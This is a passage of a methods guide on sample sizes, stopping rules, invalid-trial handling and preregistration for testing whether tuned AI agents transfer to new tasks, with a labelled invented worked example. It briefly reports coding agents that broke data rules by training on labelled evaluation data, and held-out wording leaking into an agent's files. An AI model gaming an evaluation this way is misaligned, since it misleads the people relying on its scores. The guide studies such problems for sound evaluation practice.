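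For a fixed total number of trials, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend adding questions before adding repeats. In their example, 100 questions run 4 times each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions run 40 times each. However, their formula for a confidence interval divides by the total number of trials, as if every trial were a new question. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each to show how much this mistake understates the standard error. The correct value was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 trials as separate tasks gave 2.5.

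#### Families

If the claim is about new families, the families are a sample too. Let F be the number of families, each with the same number of tasks, and g the standard deviation of the average gain between families. The standard error becomes

SE = √( g²/F + (2v/k + t²)/n )

where t is now the spread of true gains within a family. If g is 10 points, a test with four families can't reliably detect a gain below 14 points, even with unlimited tasks in each. With 12 families the limit is about 8 points.

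Treating related tasks as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading benchmark in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Too few families can also make success impossible. The sign-flipping test from the leaky-tests study needs at least six families to reach two-sided significance at the 5% level.

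### Rerunning the same 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when the same agent is run repeatedly. The study ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times on the 500 software problems of SWE-Bench-Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials.

An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. In one pair of zero-temperature runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then began one sentence slightly differently. In one run it then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

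With a standard deviation of σ between runs, the number of runs needed for each agent is

runs = 2 · (2.8 · σ / δ)²

If σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 36 runs for each of two agents would take 36,000 trials.

These figures are for detecting a gain on the same 500 tasks in every run, so their formula has no t. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to a v of about 0.11. If t were 20 points, as in the earlier table, the smallest detectable gain on new tasks would be 3.2 points with 9 runs, 2.7 points with 36 runs and 2.5 points with unlimited runs.

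*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all questions like them. A transfer claim concerns generalized accuracy, so the plan should use the formula that includes t.

### A robot agent that rewrote its own rules

In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) measured the noise in their test before tuning anything, and later had to decide what counted as one observation. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table. A tuning loop reads failed trials and rewrites the rules and facts in the agent's prompt, while the language model stays fixed.

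The loop learned from six families of tasks. Yang and Xu tested the results on eleven other families, using two held-out sets of 33 tasks each. With unlimited calls to the model, the starting agent had solved 47 of 51 pilot tasks, which left little room for improvement, so they allowed only 14 calls per trial. The starting agent then solved about 30 of the 51.

#### Measuring the noise

Three identical runs of the starting agent solved 30, 30 and 31 of the 51 pilot tasks. Results differed between runs on 20 of the tasks, but the differences happened to cancel out in the totals. Three attempts at a task give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p), so v is a third of 20/51, or 0.13.

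From this, Yang and Xu calculated that running the 33 held-out tasks once could detect a gain of about 25 points, and running them three times could detect about 14. They decided to run every held-out comparison three times.

Both figures are a best case because they assume that t is zero. The intervals that Yang and Xu later published for the tuned agents imply standard errors of 6 to 7 points. With that much noise, three runs could reliably detect a gain of 17 to 19 points.

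The tuning loop used a much looser standard. It kept a new prompt if the agent passed at least three more of 72 validation trials with no increase in unsafe trials. A prompt with no real effect would meet the first condition about 28% of the time. Yang and Xu accepted this because their claims depended on the held-out sets.

#### Gains for the tuned agents

The gains were large enough for the test to detect. On the first held-out set, the starting agent passed 42 of 99 trials, and the agents from five tuning runs passed 18 to 42 more. Three of those agents also attempted the second set and passed 38 to 40 more trials than the starting agent. The tuned agents had mainly learned to fit more robot movements into each call to the model.

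Some of these results were less precise when the researchers resampled task families instead of individual tasks. For one tuned agent, the 90% interval widened from 27 to 47 extra passes to 22 to 53. The gain did not transfer to another model, which passed 21 trials with the starting prompt and 13 with a tuned one.

Yang and Xu redesigned the loop between some of these runs after seeing held-out results. They froze the loop for six later runs, which they consider cleaner evidence. Four of those runs produced agents that gained 24 to 42 passes on the first set, and the other two kept the starting agent.

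#### Gains for the revised tuning method

Those six runs were part of a second experiment. The system could also rewrite the instructions that tell the tuning loop how to learn from failures, and one rewrite had done well in validation. Yang and Xu set their criteria before testing it on held-out tasks. They then ran the tuning loop three times with the original instructions and three times with the rewrite, starting from the same agent each time.

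| Tuning run | Passes on first held-out set (of 99) | Passes on second held-out set (of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 42 | 33 |
| Original 2 | 82 | 72 |
| Original 3 | 42 | 33 |
| Revised 1 | 79 | 81 |
| Revised 2 | 84 | 75 |
| Revised 3 | 66 | 58 |

Across its three runs, the revised method had 63 more passes than the other method on the first set (90% interval 40 to 86) and 76 more on the second (56 to 98). These results met the registered criterion for a gain.

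The intervals are misleading, though, because they account for variation across tasks but not across tuning runs. Original runs 1 and 3 both kept the starting agent, so the researchers used one set of recorded trials for both, and the pooled total counts those trials twice.

Yang and Xu noticed the problem and added a test that treats each tuning run as one observation. The six scores can be divided between the two methods, three to each, in 20 ways. On the first set, three of those divisions give the revised method a total at least as high as its real one, so p is 3/20, or 0.15. On the second set, two of them do, so p is 0.10. They conclude that three runs per method are too few to tell whether the revised method is better.

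#### The failed safety criterion

The registered criteria also required the revised method's agents to have no more unsafe trials than the original's. A trial was unsafe if the arm or gripper touched the table. The revised method's agents had two such trials and the original's had none, so Yang and Xu did not claim a verified and safe improvement.

Two contacts, both by the same agent, are too few to show that the revised method is more dangerous. The original method's agents also ran out of calls more often, so they had fewer chances to touch the table. Still, the contacts happened for a specific reason, which is that part of one finger sits 12 millimetres below the point whose position the tools report, so the agent couldn't tell how close it was to the table. A count fixed in advance was strict enough to stop the claim, but comparing the safety of the two methods would need its own, much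 larger minimum number of trials.

### How many tuning runs are enough

With three runs per method, an exact rank test could not have given p < 0.05 even if every revised run had beaten every original run. The test compares the observed order of the scores with every order that chance could produce. That result would be one of 20 possible arrangements, so the one-sided p-value would be exactly 0.05.

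| Runs of each method | Possible arrangements | Lowest one-sided p | Lowest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The three runs per coding agent in the Quran app study had the same limit.

With four runs of each method, a significant result is possible but not likely. In the robot study, scores from the same method had a standard deviation of about 18 points between tuning runs. Detecting a difference as large as the one observed would take roughly 8 to 11 runs of each method, but this estimate is uncertain because it comes from six runs.

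Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured this problem directly by running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. In each run, a coding agent had up to 40 experiments to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers scored the final program on flights the agent never saw. A comparison of two agents on the same model, using three runs of each, would have favored the agent with the lower overall average 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting the widest gaps between agents on two of the models would take 39 and 113 runs of each agent.

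Showing that a method improves on a fixed starting point takes far fewer runs, because only one side of the comparison varies. All 302 runs that followed the data rules beat the starting program. If a method is equally likely to help or harm, the chance that all five of five runs improve is 1 in 32, so five is the fewest runs that can give a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

A team that can afford only one or two tuning runs should limit its claim to the particular agent it froze.

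### Why a floor also needs a ceiling

A plan that requires "at least 100 tasks" lets the team choose when to stop. The team can test 100 tasks, see that the gain isn't quite significant, add 20 more and check again. Every check meets the minimum, so the team can stop as soon as chance produces a significant result.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect of repeated looks at the data in trials comparing two equally good treatments. The first column of figures gives the chance of at least one significant result when every look uses the 5% level. The second gives the level each look must use to keep that overall chance at 5%.

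| Equally spaced looks | False-positive rate at 5% per look | Corrected level per look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a 22.6% chance of at least one false positive. Five looks at accumulating data give a lower chance, because each look includes all the earlier data, but the chance keeps rising towards 100% as the looks continue.

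The false-alarm rate can also rise quickly. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 comparisons between game-playing agents with no true difference and monitored an ordinary confidence interval for up to 5,000 hands. The interval excluded zero at some point in 61% of the comparisons, and half of those false alarms came within the first 59 hands.

The simplest solution is to state the exact number of tasks and trials in the plan and not calculate the gain until they are all complete. Before then, people may check the logs for server failures, but they shouldn't see scores broken down by agent.

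If trials are expensive, the team can register a sequential test, which allows early stopping and corrects for it. Under Pocock's method, the team fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses the same corrected significance level at each. Pocock's example is a lymphoma trial planned around five looks. At the last one, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis but was above the corrected level of 0.0158. Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

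Other sequential tests let researchers check the results after every trial. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one for comparing robot policies. Researchers set a maximum number of trials and can stop earlier if the result is clear. This saves the most trials when the two policies differ widely in performance. The plan has to name the specific test, because some control false positives only approximately. In the *AV-AIVAT* simulation, one interval designed for continuous monitoring gave no false positives, while another had a false positive rate of 10.4%.

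In a transfer test, each look at the results should come after both agents have completed all their planned trials on a block of tasks. The tasks should be in random order so that an early block isn't easier than the rest. The minimum number of trials sets the earliest possible look, and the maximum sets the last one.

Stopping early also tends to make the estimated gain too large, because a test is most likely to stop when the measured gain is higher than the true one.

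### Which trials count

The minimums count only valid trials, so the plan has to define an invalid one. This is hard because a technical fault can look like a failed task. According to their incident log, Yang and Xu counted 30 trials in their first tuning run as failures although the connection to the model had broken. Later, the robot's vision service went offline, and the checker marked the trial as a failed task even though the agent had correctly reported that it couldn't see. They now rerun any trial with a connection error in the vision service, whatever its result. Of 12,528 recorded trials, 313 (about 2.5%) were invalid.

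The words "whatever its result" matter because a team that looks for faults only in failed trials gives some failures a second chance while letting every success stand. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and harmless connection warnings appear in 10% of its logs. Rerunning only the failures with warnings would raise its measured success rate to 52.5%. If the team examined the tuned agent's failures more carefully than the baseline's, it would tend to measure a gain even if tuning had no effect.

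Faults caused by the agent are different. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka counted a run as a failed attempt if its final program crashed during scoring. They also reported results with and without runs that broke the data rules, such as by training on labelled evaluation data. Removing ten such runs out of 312 lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the differences between averages. Rule-breaking would therefore distort the result much more for a team that reports only the best of several tuned agents than for one that reports an average.

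These rules cover most cases:

1. A trial is invalid only if the log shows a listed fault outside the agent, such as a server outage. The same check applies to successes and failures and to both agents.
2. The team reruns an invalid trial from the beginning, up to a fixed number of times. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a preregistered study of how agents hand work to each other, allows three attempts in total for one class of fault.
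3. If a trial is still invalid after the last attempt, the team removes that task for both agents and reports it.
4. If invalid trials exceed a stated share, or are much more common for one agent, there is no verdict until someone has found the cause. Otherwise, dropping the hardest tasks of an agent that makes more calls could flatter it.

### When the data fall short of a floor

The team should order slightly more tasks than the minimum. If the minimum is 300 and the team expects to lose 5% of tasks, it needs about 316. All 316 count toward the fixed total, so the team can't hold back the spare tasks and add them only if the result is disappointing.

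If too few valid tasks remain, the team reports "insufficient data" and presents the estimate as descriptive only. It may finish trials that an outage interrupted, because they were already in the plan. It may not lower the minimum, or add new tasks after seeing the gain.

*Signed but Not Safe* set a minimum of 60 usable pairs for a hypothesis to enter the confirmatory tests. The researchers expected one hypothesis to fall short, but it reached 61, so it stayed in. They had also ruled out adding samples after seeing results. Before the main study, they ran a pilot only to check whether the equipment worked, without estimating any effect. If more than 10% of final answers in the pilot had the wrong format, they would stop the study until they had registered a new version.

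Sometimes the calculation shows beforehand that a test can't include enough trials to detect the expected difference. In the robot memory study, Tu had found a difference of 1 point between two kinds of training text and considered repeating the comparison on a second task. With 100 trials per group, a difference would have had to be at least 12 or 13 points to be significant, so Tu registered a decision not to run the comparison. Tu kept the test of looking up lessons during the task because it had a 76% chance of detecting a gain of 20 points.

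Controls also need a minimum number of trials. *Wrist-transfer screen* (2026), a robotics notebook entry from August, describes a test of whether a robot policy uses the camera on its wrist. As a control, the researchers blacked out the overhead camera, which they knew the policy needed. Their plan allowed no conclusion about the wrist camera unless this control had a clear effect. They ran 100 trials for each wrist test but only 25 for the control. The share of trials in which the robot moved the object changed by 16 points, with an interval from −12 to +44, so they had to stop without a conclusion. With 100 trials, the interval would have been about half as wide, and the same 16-point change would have just excluded zero.

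## Locking the plan, handling deviations and reporting

A decision rule constrains a transfer test only if the team wrote it before the held-out run, so the team has to leave a record that shows readers the rule came first. The plan will probably need some changes, and the final report has to describe each one and what the team had already seen when it made the change.

### Showing that the plan came first

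The table compares the records that teams commonly use.

| Record | What it shows | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a public registry | This exact plan existed on this date | A run before that date |
| Commit pushed to a public repository | The order in which the files changed | A false date, a rewritten history or an earlier run |
| Published hash of a private file | The file that the team reveals later is the one it hashed | Other hashed plans that the team never reveals, or an earlier run |
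| Answers held by a third party | Nobody could check an agent against these answers without the custodian | Leaked answers, or answers that the team worked out for itself |

A commit date is weak evidence of when a plan was locked. Git, the version-control system that most software teams use, takes the date from the author's own computer, and the owner of a repository can replace its history. Metoyer's public protocol for the searched-rewards study has this weakness unless someone else holds a copy. Depositing the commit's identifier in a registry fixes the problem.

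A hash has no date, so the team has to publish it somewhere that records one. A dishonest team could publish the hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that succeeded. To prevent this, the team can list every hash in one registry entry and promise to release all the files. If a private file is very short, such as a one-word prediction, readers could discover its contents by hashing every likely answer. The team can prevent this by adding a line of random characters to the file before hashing it.

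*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) combined several of these methods. Zhang asked three language models to work out the laws of invented or outdated physics from everyday descriptions. For each imaginary world, a single file held the predictions, the pass and fail criteria, the exact prompts and the judging scripts. Before generating any data, Zhang wrote the file's hash into its header and tagged the commit. At every later commit, a program recalculated the hash and rejected the commit if it no longer matched.

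After every call, Zhang's program also compared the model version that the provider reported with the registered one, and stopped if they differed. If a criterion turned out to be flawed, Zhang would leave the old file in place and put the correction in a new file with its own hash and tag.

Zhang calls this preregistration irreversible, which is too strong. The check catches careless edits, but whoever controls the repository could change a criterion, recalculate the hash and update the header. Zhang argues that the repository's history would reveal such a change, which is true if an outsider has a copy of it.

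#### The unlogged earlier run

A registry entry, a commit or a hash can't prove that a team chose its metric before seeing the results. The team could run both agents on the held-out tasks on Monday, see which metric favours the tuned agent, and register that metric on Tuesday, and every date in the record would still be genuine. Billing records from the model provider make such a run harder to hide, but the team could have used another account.

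It is better to make any run before registration impossible. An outside group can withhold the tasks and answers until the team has registered its plan, then run or score each agent once. Withholding only the answers is not enough, because people who can read a task can often judge whether an agent solved it. If a benchmark releases new tasks every month, the team can instead commit to using the first release after registration.

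### Registering a test on a future model

The same approach works with models. Some researchers use language models to label data and then test hypotheses on the labels, which lets them adjust the prompt until they get the result they want. One proposed safeguard has three steps:

1. Finish the procedure on current models.
2. Register the analysis together with a list of eligible future models.
3. Run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

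Nobody can have adjusted a prompt to suit a model that didn't exist.

The original evaluation of this protocol used two tasks with known answers, 20 models and 11 configurations. When a configuration had produced a false result on one model, the protocol would have stopped that result from carrying over in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In a preregistered test of the protocol, seven configurations gave a false result on the earlier model, and six of those did not give one on the first eligible new model.

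About a quarter of the false results would still have survived. These figures also don't measure how often a real effect would survive the change of model. That rate matters more for a tuned agent, because its gain may be real but specific to one model.

The protocol gives a clean test of whether a tuned harness helps a model that its developers never used. Both the tuned and the original harness have to run on the new model, since a better model could raise the score with either harness. If the gain disappears, the earlier gain may have been luck, or the tuned harness may have fixed a weakness that the new model doesn't have. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

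The test still needs held-out tasks, as any test on a new model does. The protocol can't be used for an agent tuned by changing its weights, because those weights belong to the old model. The team would have to repeat the tuning on the new model, which would test the tuning method instead of the frozen agent.

The plan must define "eligible" tightly enough that nobody can skip an inconvenient release. The eligible model could be the first dated model that a named provider offers through its public interface after registration, with no verdict if none appears within six months. The verdict should also name the model, because one success is weak evidence about models in general.

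### Registration as a stage of the work

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an AI evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the team submits its plan to a time-stamped repository. It then runs pilots, fixes any problems and documents the changes before collecting the full data. Finally, it adds a report to the registration that explains every deviation. The accompanying paper, *PREP-Eval*, says that a plan is not "carved in stone" and that a team can always return to an earlier phase.

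This protocol covers every kind of AI evaluation, and parts of it are too loose for a transfer test. In the analysis phase, the team first explores the data and may adjust its analysis plan before running the planned analysis. Anyone who can see each agent's scores at that point could fit the analysis to the result. In a transfer test, the team should look only for missing files and technical faults until it has calculated the registered result. Its pilots should also use development tasks, so that they reveal nothing about the held-out set.

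In July 2026, similar advice for outside evaluators came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that used to call itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Best Practice* says they should specify what they are evaluating for before they run anything. If they refine the procedure as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The document formally excludes evaluations of agents but says many of its practices apply to them. For a held-out test, the record also needs to include what the team had already seen when it made each change.

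### When the plan has to change

Suppose that halfway through a held-out run, someone notices that the scorer rejects correct answers if they end with a blank line. The scorer needs fixing, but the fix could help one agent more than the other. The team can handle it like this:

1. Stop the affected runs and stop looking at scores.
2. Write down how many trials have finished, who has seen any results, and whether those results were separated by agent.
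3. Write an amendment that gives the problem, the change, the reason and the trials it covers.
4. Register the amendment before running or rescoring those trials.
5. Keep the old plan, the old scorer and all the original output.
6. Apply the change to both agents, and to successes as well as failures.
7. Report the result under the registered scorer beside the result under the new one.

How much the amended result is worth depends on what the team knew.

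| What the team had seen | Status of the amended result |
|---|---|
| No held-out results | Confirmatory, under the amended plan |
| Error logs, or scores that don't reveal which agent did better | Confirmatory, with the change described beside it |
| Scores for each agent | Exploratory until the team repeats the test on new tasks |

The last row applies even when the scorer has an obvious bug, because people look harder for bugs when they dislike a result. Even a series of genuine fixes can therefore bias the outcome.

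A plan can avoid some amendments by including rules for foreseeable problems. In the physics study, for example, two language models judged each answer. Zhang registered a rule that if they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers, a person would settle every disputed case.

#### Twenty amendments and a stop rule

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied agents whose search tool keeps returning useless results. Most of the agents recognised that the results were useless but kept searching, so the researchers tested a harness rule that makes an agent answer after it judges five results in a row useless. They made 20 amendments to their plan and froze each one before the runs it governed.

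The first amendment fixed a control that would hardly ever have made an agent stop. The original plan compared the harness rule with a random signal, like a coin flip, that labeled results useless, but a fair coin almost never produces five "useless" labels in a row. The researchers replaced it with a random signal that labeled results useless as often as each model did on development questions.

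The registered index compared how often agents answered after four or five failed results with how often they answered after one or two. An agent that simply waits a few steps before answering would also score well on this index, regardless of the results. A later amendment therefore introduced a measure that compares agents at the same step. The researchers had already seen earlier results on the same questions when they defined this measure, so they registered it as the primary measure for 300 fresh questions. All nineteen registered tests on those questions passed.

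The plan also had a stop rule. If the main test failed for two of the three smaller models, the researchers would withdraw their claim that the harness rule helps. The test passed for all three, with gains of 2.6 to 6.4 points. Writing down the stop rule was still worthwhile, because readers can see which result would have made the researchers give up the claim.

Zhang and colleagues list six deviations separately and explain how much each could have mattered. For example, they let one model write 8,192 new tokens per step instead of the registered 2,048, but only 25 of its 7,141 outputs exceeded the registered limit. Another deviation could change a verdict. Some agents had copied part of the answer template into their answers, and the researchers repaired these answers with one fixed procedure. In a repeat of one comparison, Qwen3-8B failed on the raw answers and passed on the repaired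 ones. The researchers kept the raw result as the main one and reported the repaired result beside it.

The researchers kept the plan and its amendments in a single document that they only added to, but they didn't deposit it with an outside registry. This is the weak point, because readers have to trust the researchers about the dates.

An amendment can also withdraw a test. *Explore or Confirm?*, the study of how agents choose what to measure, registered a limit on repeat measurements. In trial runs, the agents responded to the limit by proposing new candidates, most of which didn't work. The study dropped the limit before its main run, and the paper reports the change.

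#### A null result from the wrong test

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a more serious deviation. The researchers froze their plan on 17 June 2026. They predicted that agents collecting trade records would do worse if faults grew more severe as the agents progressed than if faults stayed constant at the same average level. The plan specified the benchmark's own scorer and an agent that does all the work itself, including removing duplicate records.

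The first run used a different agent and a different outcome. The model decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault, and the harness handled the rest. The outcome was the share of records retrieved. The difference was 0.000 for all three models, but the models did not skip in any of the 120 episodes, and skipping was the only choice that could have changed their scores. The null result was therefore almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis.

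The researchers disclosed the deviation and ran the test again as registered.

| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different agent and outcome | Deviation | No difference for any model |
| Registered agent and scorer | Confirmatory | A penalty of 0.011 for GPT-5 (0.002 to 0.023), and no clear effect for Llama or Claude |
| The same episodes, checked against the correct records | Unregistered check | About zero for GPT-5 |

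Under the plan, an effect in at least one frontier reasoning model counted as success, so the GPT-5 result met the criterion. But GPT-5's records were equally correct under both kinds of stress. The difference in scores came from components that don't depend on whether the records are correct.

The paper's results section explains this clearly, but its limitations section still describes the null result from the first run as the preregistered result. The preregistered result is the small GPT-5 effect, even though it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A Holm correction for three models would raise its p-value from 0.034 to about 0.10, and the unregistered check points the other way.

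Extending EMMA's fingerprint check from the tasks to both agents and the scorer would prevent this mistake.

### Three labels for decisions

A choice made after seeing some data but before seeing the data it affects is neither fully confirmatory nor fully exploratory. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses three labels instead of two. The study found that some language models are much more likely to predict unpredictable events, such as the price of bitcoin in 30 days, if they see a professional-looking panel of market data, even when its numbers are invented. Aggarwal then trained a small model to decline such questions.

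| Label | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Declared before the data existed | Answerable control questions, to catch a model that declines everything |
| Declared before the relevant data, but after other data | A new mix of training prompts, chosen after one training run failed and before the next |
| Post hoc | A more lenient program for reading the models' decisions |

The middle label is useful for tuned agents because most amendments belong there.

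The lenient program deals with a problem that could easily occur in a transfer test. One of the trained models had started writing its decision after a different heading. The original program couldn't read 13.2% of that model's outputs, and the lenient program couldn't read 0.5%. For the 12 frontier models in the study, both programs failed on 2.2%. With the original program alone, a harmless change of format would have made the trained model look worse than it was. Aggarwal applied the lenient program to every model and reported both sets of figures.

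The paper's labels aren't consistent, though. One equivalence test checked whether the effects of real and partly invented panels differed by less than 5 points. The main text calls this margin pre-specified, but the appendix says Aggarwal chose it after seeing the estimate. The difference was 0.7 points, with a 90% interval from −2.1 to 3.1, so the test would have failed with a margin of 3 points.

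Aggarwal also abandoned a metric. The project notes had set a target of 42 for it before any training, but the released preregistration didn't include it. A model that declined every question would have scored 50, so reaching the target would have meant very little. That is a good reason to distrust the metric, but Aggarwal also left out the scores. Reporting them with the explanation would have been better, because readers could then have seen whether the abandoned metric had also given an unwelcome result.

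The appendix ends with predictions that turned out wrong. For instance, Aggarwal expected that removing 24 sports questions from the training data would make the model worse at declining new sports questions, but it didn't. A list like this takes a few lines and shows readers that the predictions could fail.

### What goes in the report

The report should list every registered test with its outcome, including any that failed or never ran. Zhang and colleagues do this for the original plan and all its amendments. They give each test's prediction, models, decision rule and result, and another table links each main claim to its supporting tests. One listed test failed because the harness rule's average gain for Claude Sonnet 5 was 2.2 points, with a p-value of 0.051. The list of deviations includes a planned condition that the researchers never ran.

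For a transfer test, each row needs the version of the plan that governed the test, the planned and actual numbers of tasks and trials, the estimate with its interval, the verdict and any deviation. Exploratory results go in a separate table so that nobody mistakes them for registered successes.

Readers should still compare the report with the plan, because people don't always disclose their changes. Carro and colleagues point to medicine, where the incentive to show that drugs work often kept evidence of ineffectiveness or side effects hidden. They argue that commercial AI developers have a similar incentive to choose the benchmarks, comparisons and metrics that make their systems look good.

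Unregistered checks also belong in the report when they weaken a registered result. In *Explore or Confirm?*, GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple scripted strategy by 0.28 on one protein dataset, with a registered interval from 0.06 to 0.53. But Sol had chosen the same candidate in 12 of its 30 runs, and the registered analysis counted those as 12 independent successes. Resampling by candidate widened the interval, which then ran from −0.01 to 0.74. The paper reports both intervals and calls the lead uncertain.

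### Repeating a result that matters

A result can pass a registered test and still fail to replicate. The same study compared prompts in six registered contrasts, and only one passed after a Holm correction across all six. In that contrast, giving DeepSeek V3.1 an explicit rule for selecting its final candidate improved the value of its choice by 0.0699, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0075. In the registered repeat described earlier, on 120 new seeds, the improvement was only 0.008.

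The two estimates differ by about two standard errors, more than chance usually produces. However, the researchers repeated this contrast because it was the only one of six that had succeeded, so selection on noise had probably inflated its first estimate. A Holm correction doesn't remove that inflation. The researchers added a note to the original result in their table saying that it didn't replicate, and they don't claim that stating a selection rule helps agents.

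The harness rule for useless searches did better, raising success on the 300 fresh questions by 3.0 to 6.1 points, close to the original gains.

A team that expects others to rely on its result can seal a second held-out set at the start for a repeat test. If the verdict on the first set is positive, the team runs the same frozen agents on the second set under the same decision rule and reports both results. The second estimate is better to quote because the team didn't select it for being high.

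## A complete protocol worked through with numbers

This example, including its results, is invented. An online shop uses an agent that answers customers' messages, looks up orders, changes addresses and issues refunds. A team has tuned the agent's prompts and tools on a few kinds of request and wants to claim that the agent now handles new kinds better too. The costs and benefits are the same as in the earlier pricing example, so the smallest worthwhile gain is again 5 points.

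### The protocol

| Line | Registered wording | Later choice it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The gain transfers to new families of request at this shop, with this model. | Narrowing the claim to the families that improved |
| Agents | The tuned and untuned agents, with a hash of every prompt, tool and setting. Both use the same dated model version and the same limits. | Repairing a prompt after a bad first day |
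| Tasks | 120 held-out tasks, ten in each of 12 families not used in tuning, with a hash of the files. | Swapping out tasks that the tuned agent fails |
| Trials | Four per task and agent, 960 in all. The agents alternate, in random task order. Nobody calculates the gain until the end. | Stopping early, or adding trials to a near miss |
| Success | The final order database matches the correct one exactly. Timeouts and refusals are failures. | Giving partial credit |
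| Metric | Tuned minus untuned success rate on each task, averaged over tasks. | Switching to pass@4 or reweighting the families |
| Interval (draft) | 95%, from the spread of the 120 paired differences. | Trying several methods and keeping the narrowest interval |
| Smallest worthwhile gain | 5 points. | Lowering the bar to 3 |
| Verdict | "Transfer" if the interval lies above zero and the estimate is at least 5. "No worthwhile transfer" if the upper end is below 5. Otherwise "inconclusive". | Calling a weak result "promising" |
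| Invalid trials | A trial is invalid only if the log shows that a service outside the agent was down. The team reruns it for both agents, at most twice. | Rerunning only the tuned agent's failures |
| Floor | Eight complete tasks in every family. If a family falls short, the team finishes the interrupted trials within 14 days. If it still falls short, the verdict is "insufficient data". | Dropping an awkward family |
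| Other measures | Cost per trial and wrong refunds, which can't change the verdict. | Promoting whichever measure looks best |
| Publication | The result, all trial counts and all deviations, within 30 days, whatever the verdict. | Keeping a bad result private |

The interval line is a draft because the team hasn't yet checked how much tasks in the same family resemble each other.

The rule for invalid trials covers both agents because a fault can affect one side of a comparison without leaving a clear trace. *ETA* (2026), which describes an agent for embodied tasks, has a similar rule that invalidates the whole pair if a fault may have affected one side.

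Before locking the task line, the team should search the tuned agent's files for wording that appears only in the held-out tasks. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, found five such phrases in the synonym list of an agent that answers business questions from a database. The phrases matched all 16 test questions that the agent was supposed to recognise as ambiguous, but no development or validation questions. Lee removed them before the test but still describes the test set as exposed, because someone who had seen the questions had also made other design decisions.

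### Where the planning figures come from

The team assumes a within-task variance, v, of 0.13 and a standard deviation of true gains between tasks, t, of 0.15, or 15 points. Treating the tasks as independent, the variance formula gives

SE = √( (2 × 0.13 / 4 + 0.15²) / 120 ) = 0.027

The standard error is 2.7 points. The interval extends 5.3 points on either side of the estimate, and the minimum detectable effect is 7.6 points.

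Published results suggest that 0.13 is a reasonable value for v. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the chance of one success minus the chance of two in a row is p − p², which equals p(1 − p), the variance of a single trial. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (Lin, Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports both chances, as pass^1 and pass^2, for untuned agents on a customer-service benchmark. On retail tasks, one agent had a pass^1 of 48.2% and a pass^2 of 35.6%, so v was about 0.126. The paper's results for a smaller model imply values from 0.07 to 0.12. The software-engineering runs by Bjarnason and colleagues imply about 0.11.

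There is less evidence for the assumed t of 15 points. Wang found that, in paired comparisons of language models, rerunning the same questions usually adds more noise than drawing different questions. The assumed values fit that pattern, since the standard deviation of the chance error in a single pair of trials is 51 points, much larger than t. But if t were 30 points, the half-width would be 7.0 instead of 5.3.

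The planned precision is close to what others have achieved. The interval for Mitra and Saluja's 114 customer-service conversations had a half-width of 4.6 points. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes running an unchanged retail agent twice, three days apart. The two runs differed by 0.00 points, with an interval from −6.98 to +7.27.

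### Three possible results

| Estimated gain | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +8 | 2.7 to 13.3 | Transfer |
| +3 | −2.3 to 8.3 | Inconclusive |
| −1 | −6.3 to 4.3 | No worthwhile transfer |

The estimated gain of 8 points meets both conditions for transfer. The true gain could still be below 5 points, because the interval goes down to 2.7. The team can claim a gain and report 8 points as its best estimate.

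The interval around the +3 estimate includes both a small loss and a gain well above 5 points. A team hoping for success might call this "a positive trend", while a critic could cite the same interval to call it a failure.

The interval around the estimate of −1 excludes a gain of 5 points but includes a loss of 6. It would therefore fail the two-sided rule in *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write program-checking tools. That rule requires the whole interval to lie between −5 and +5.

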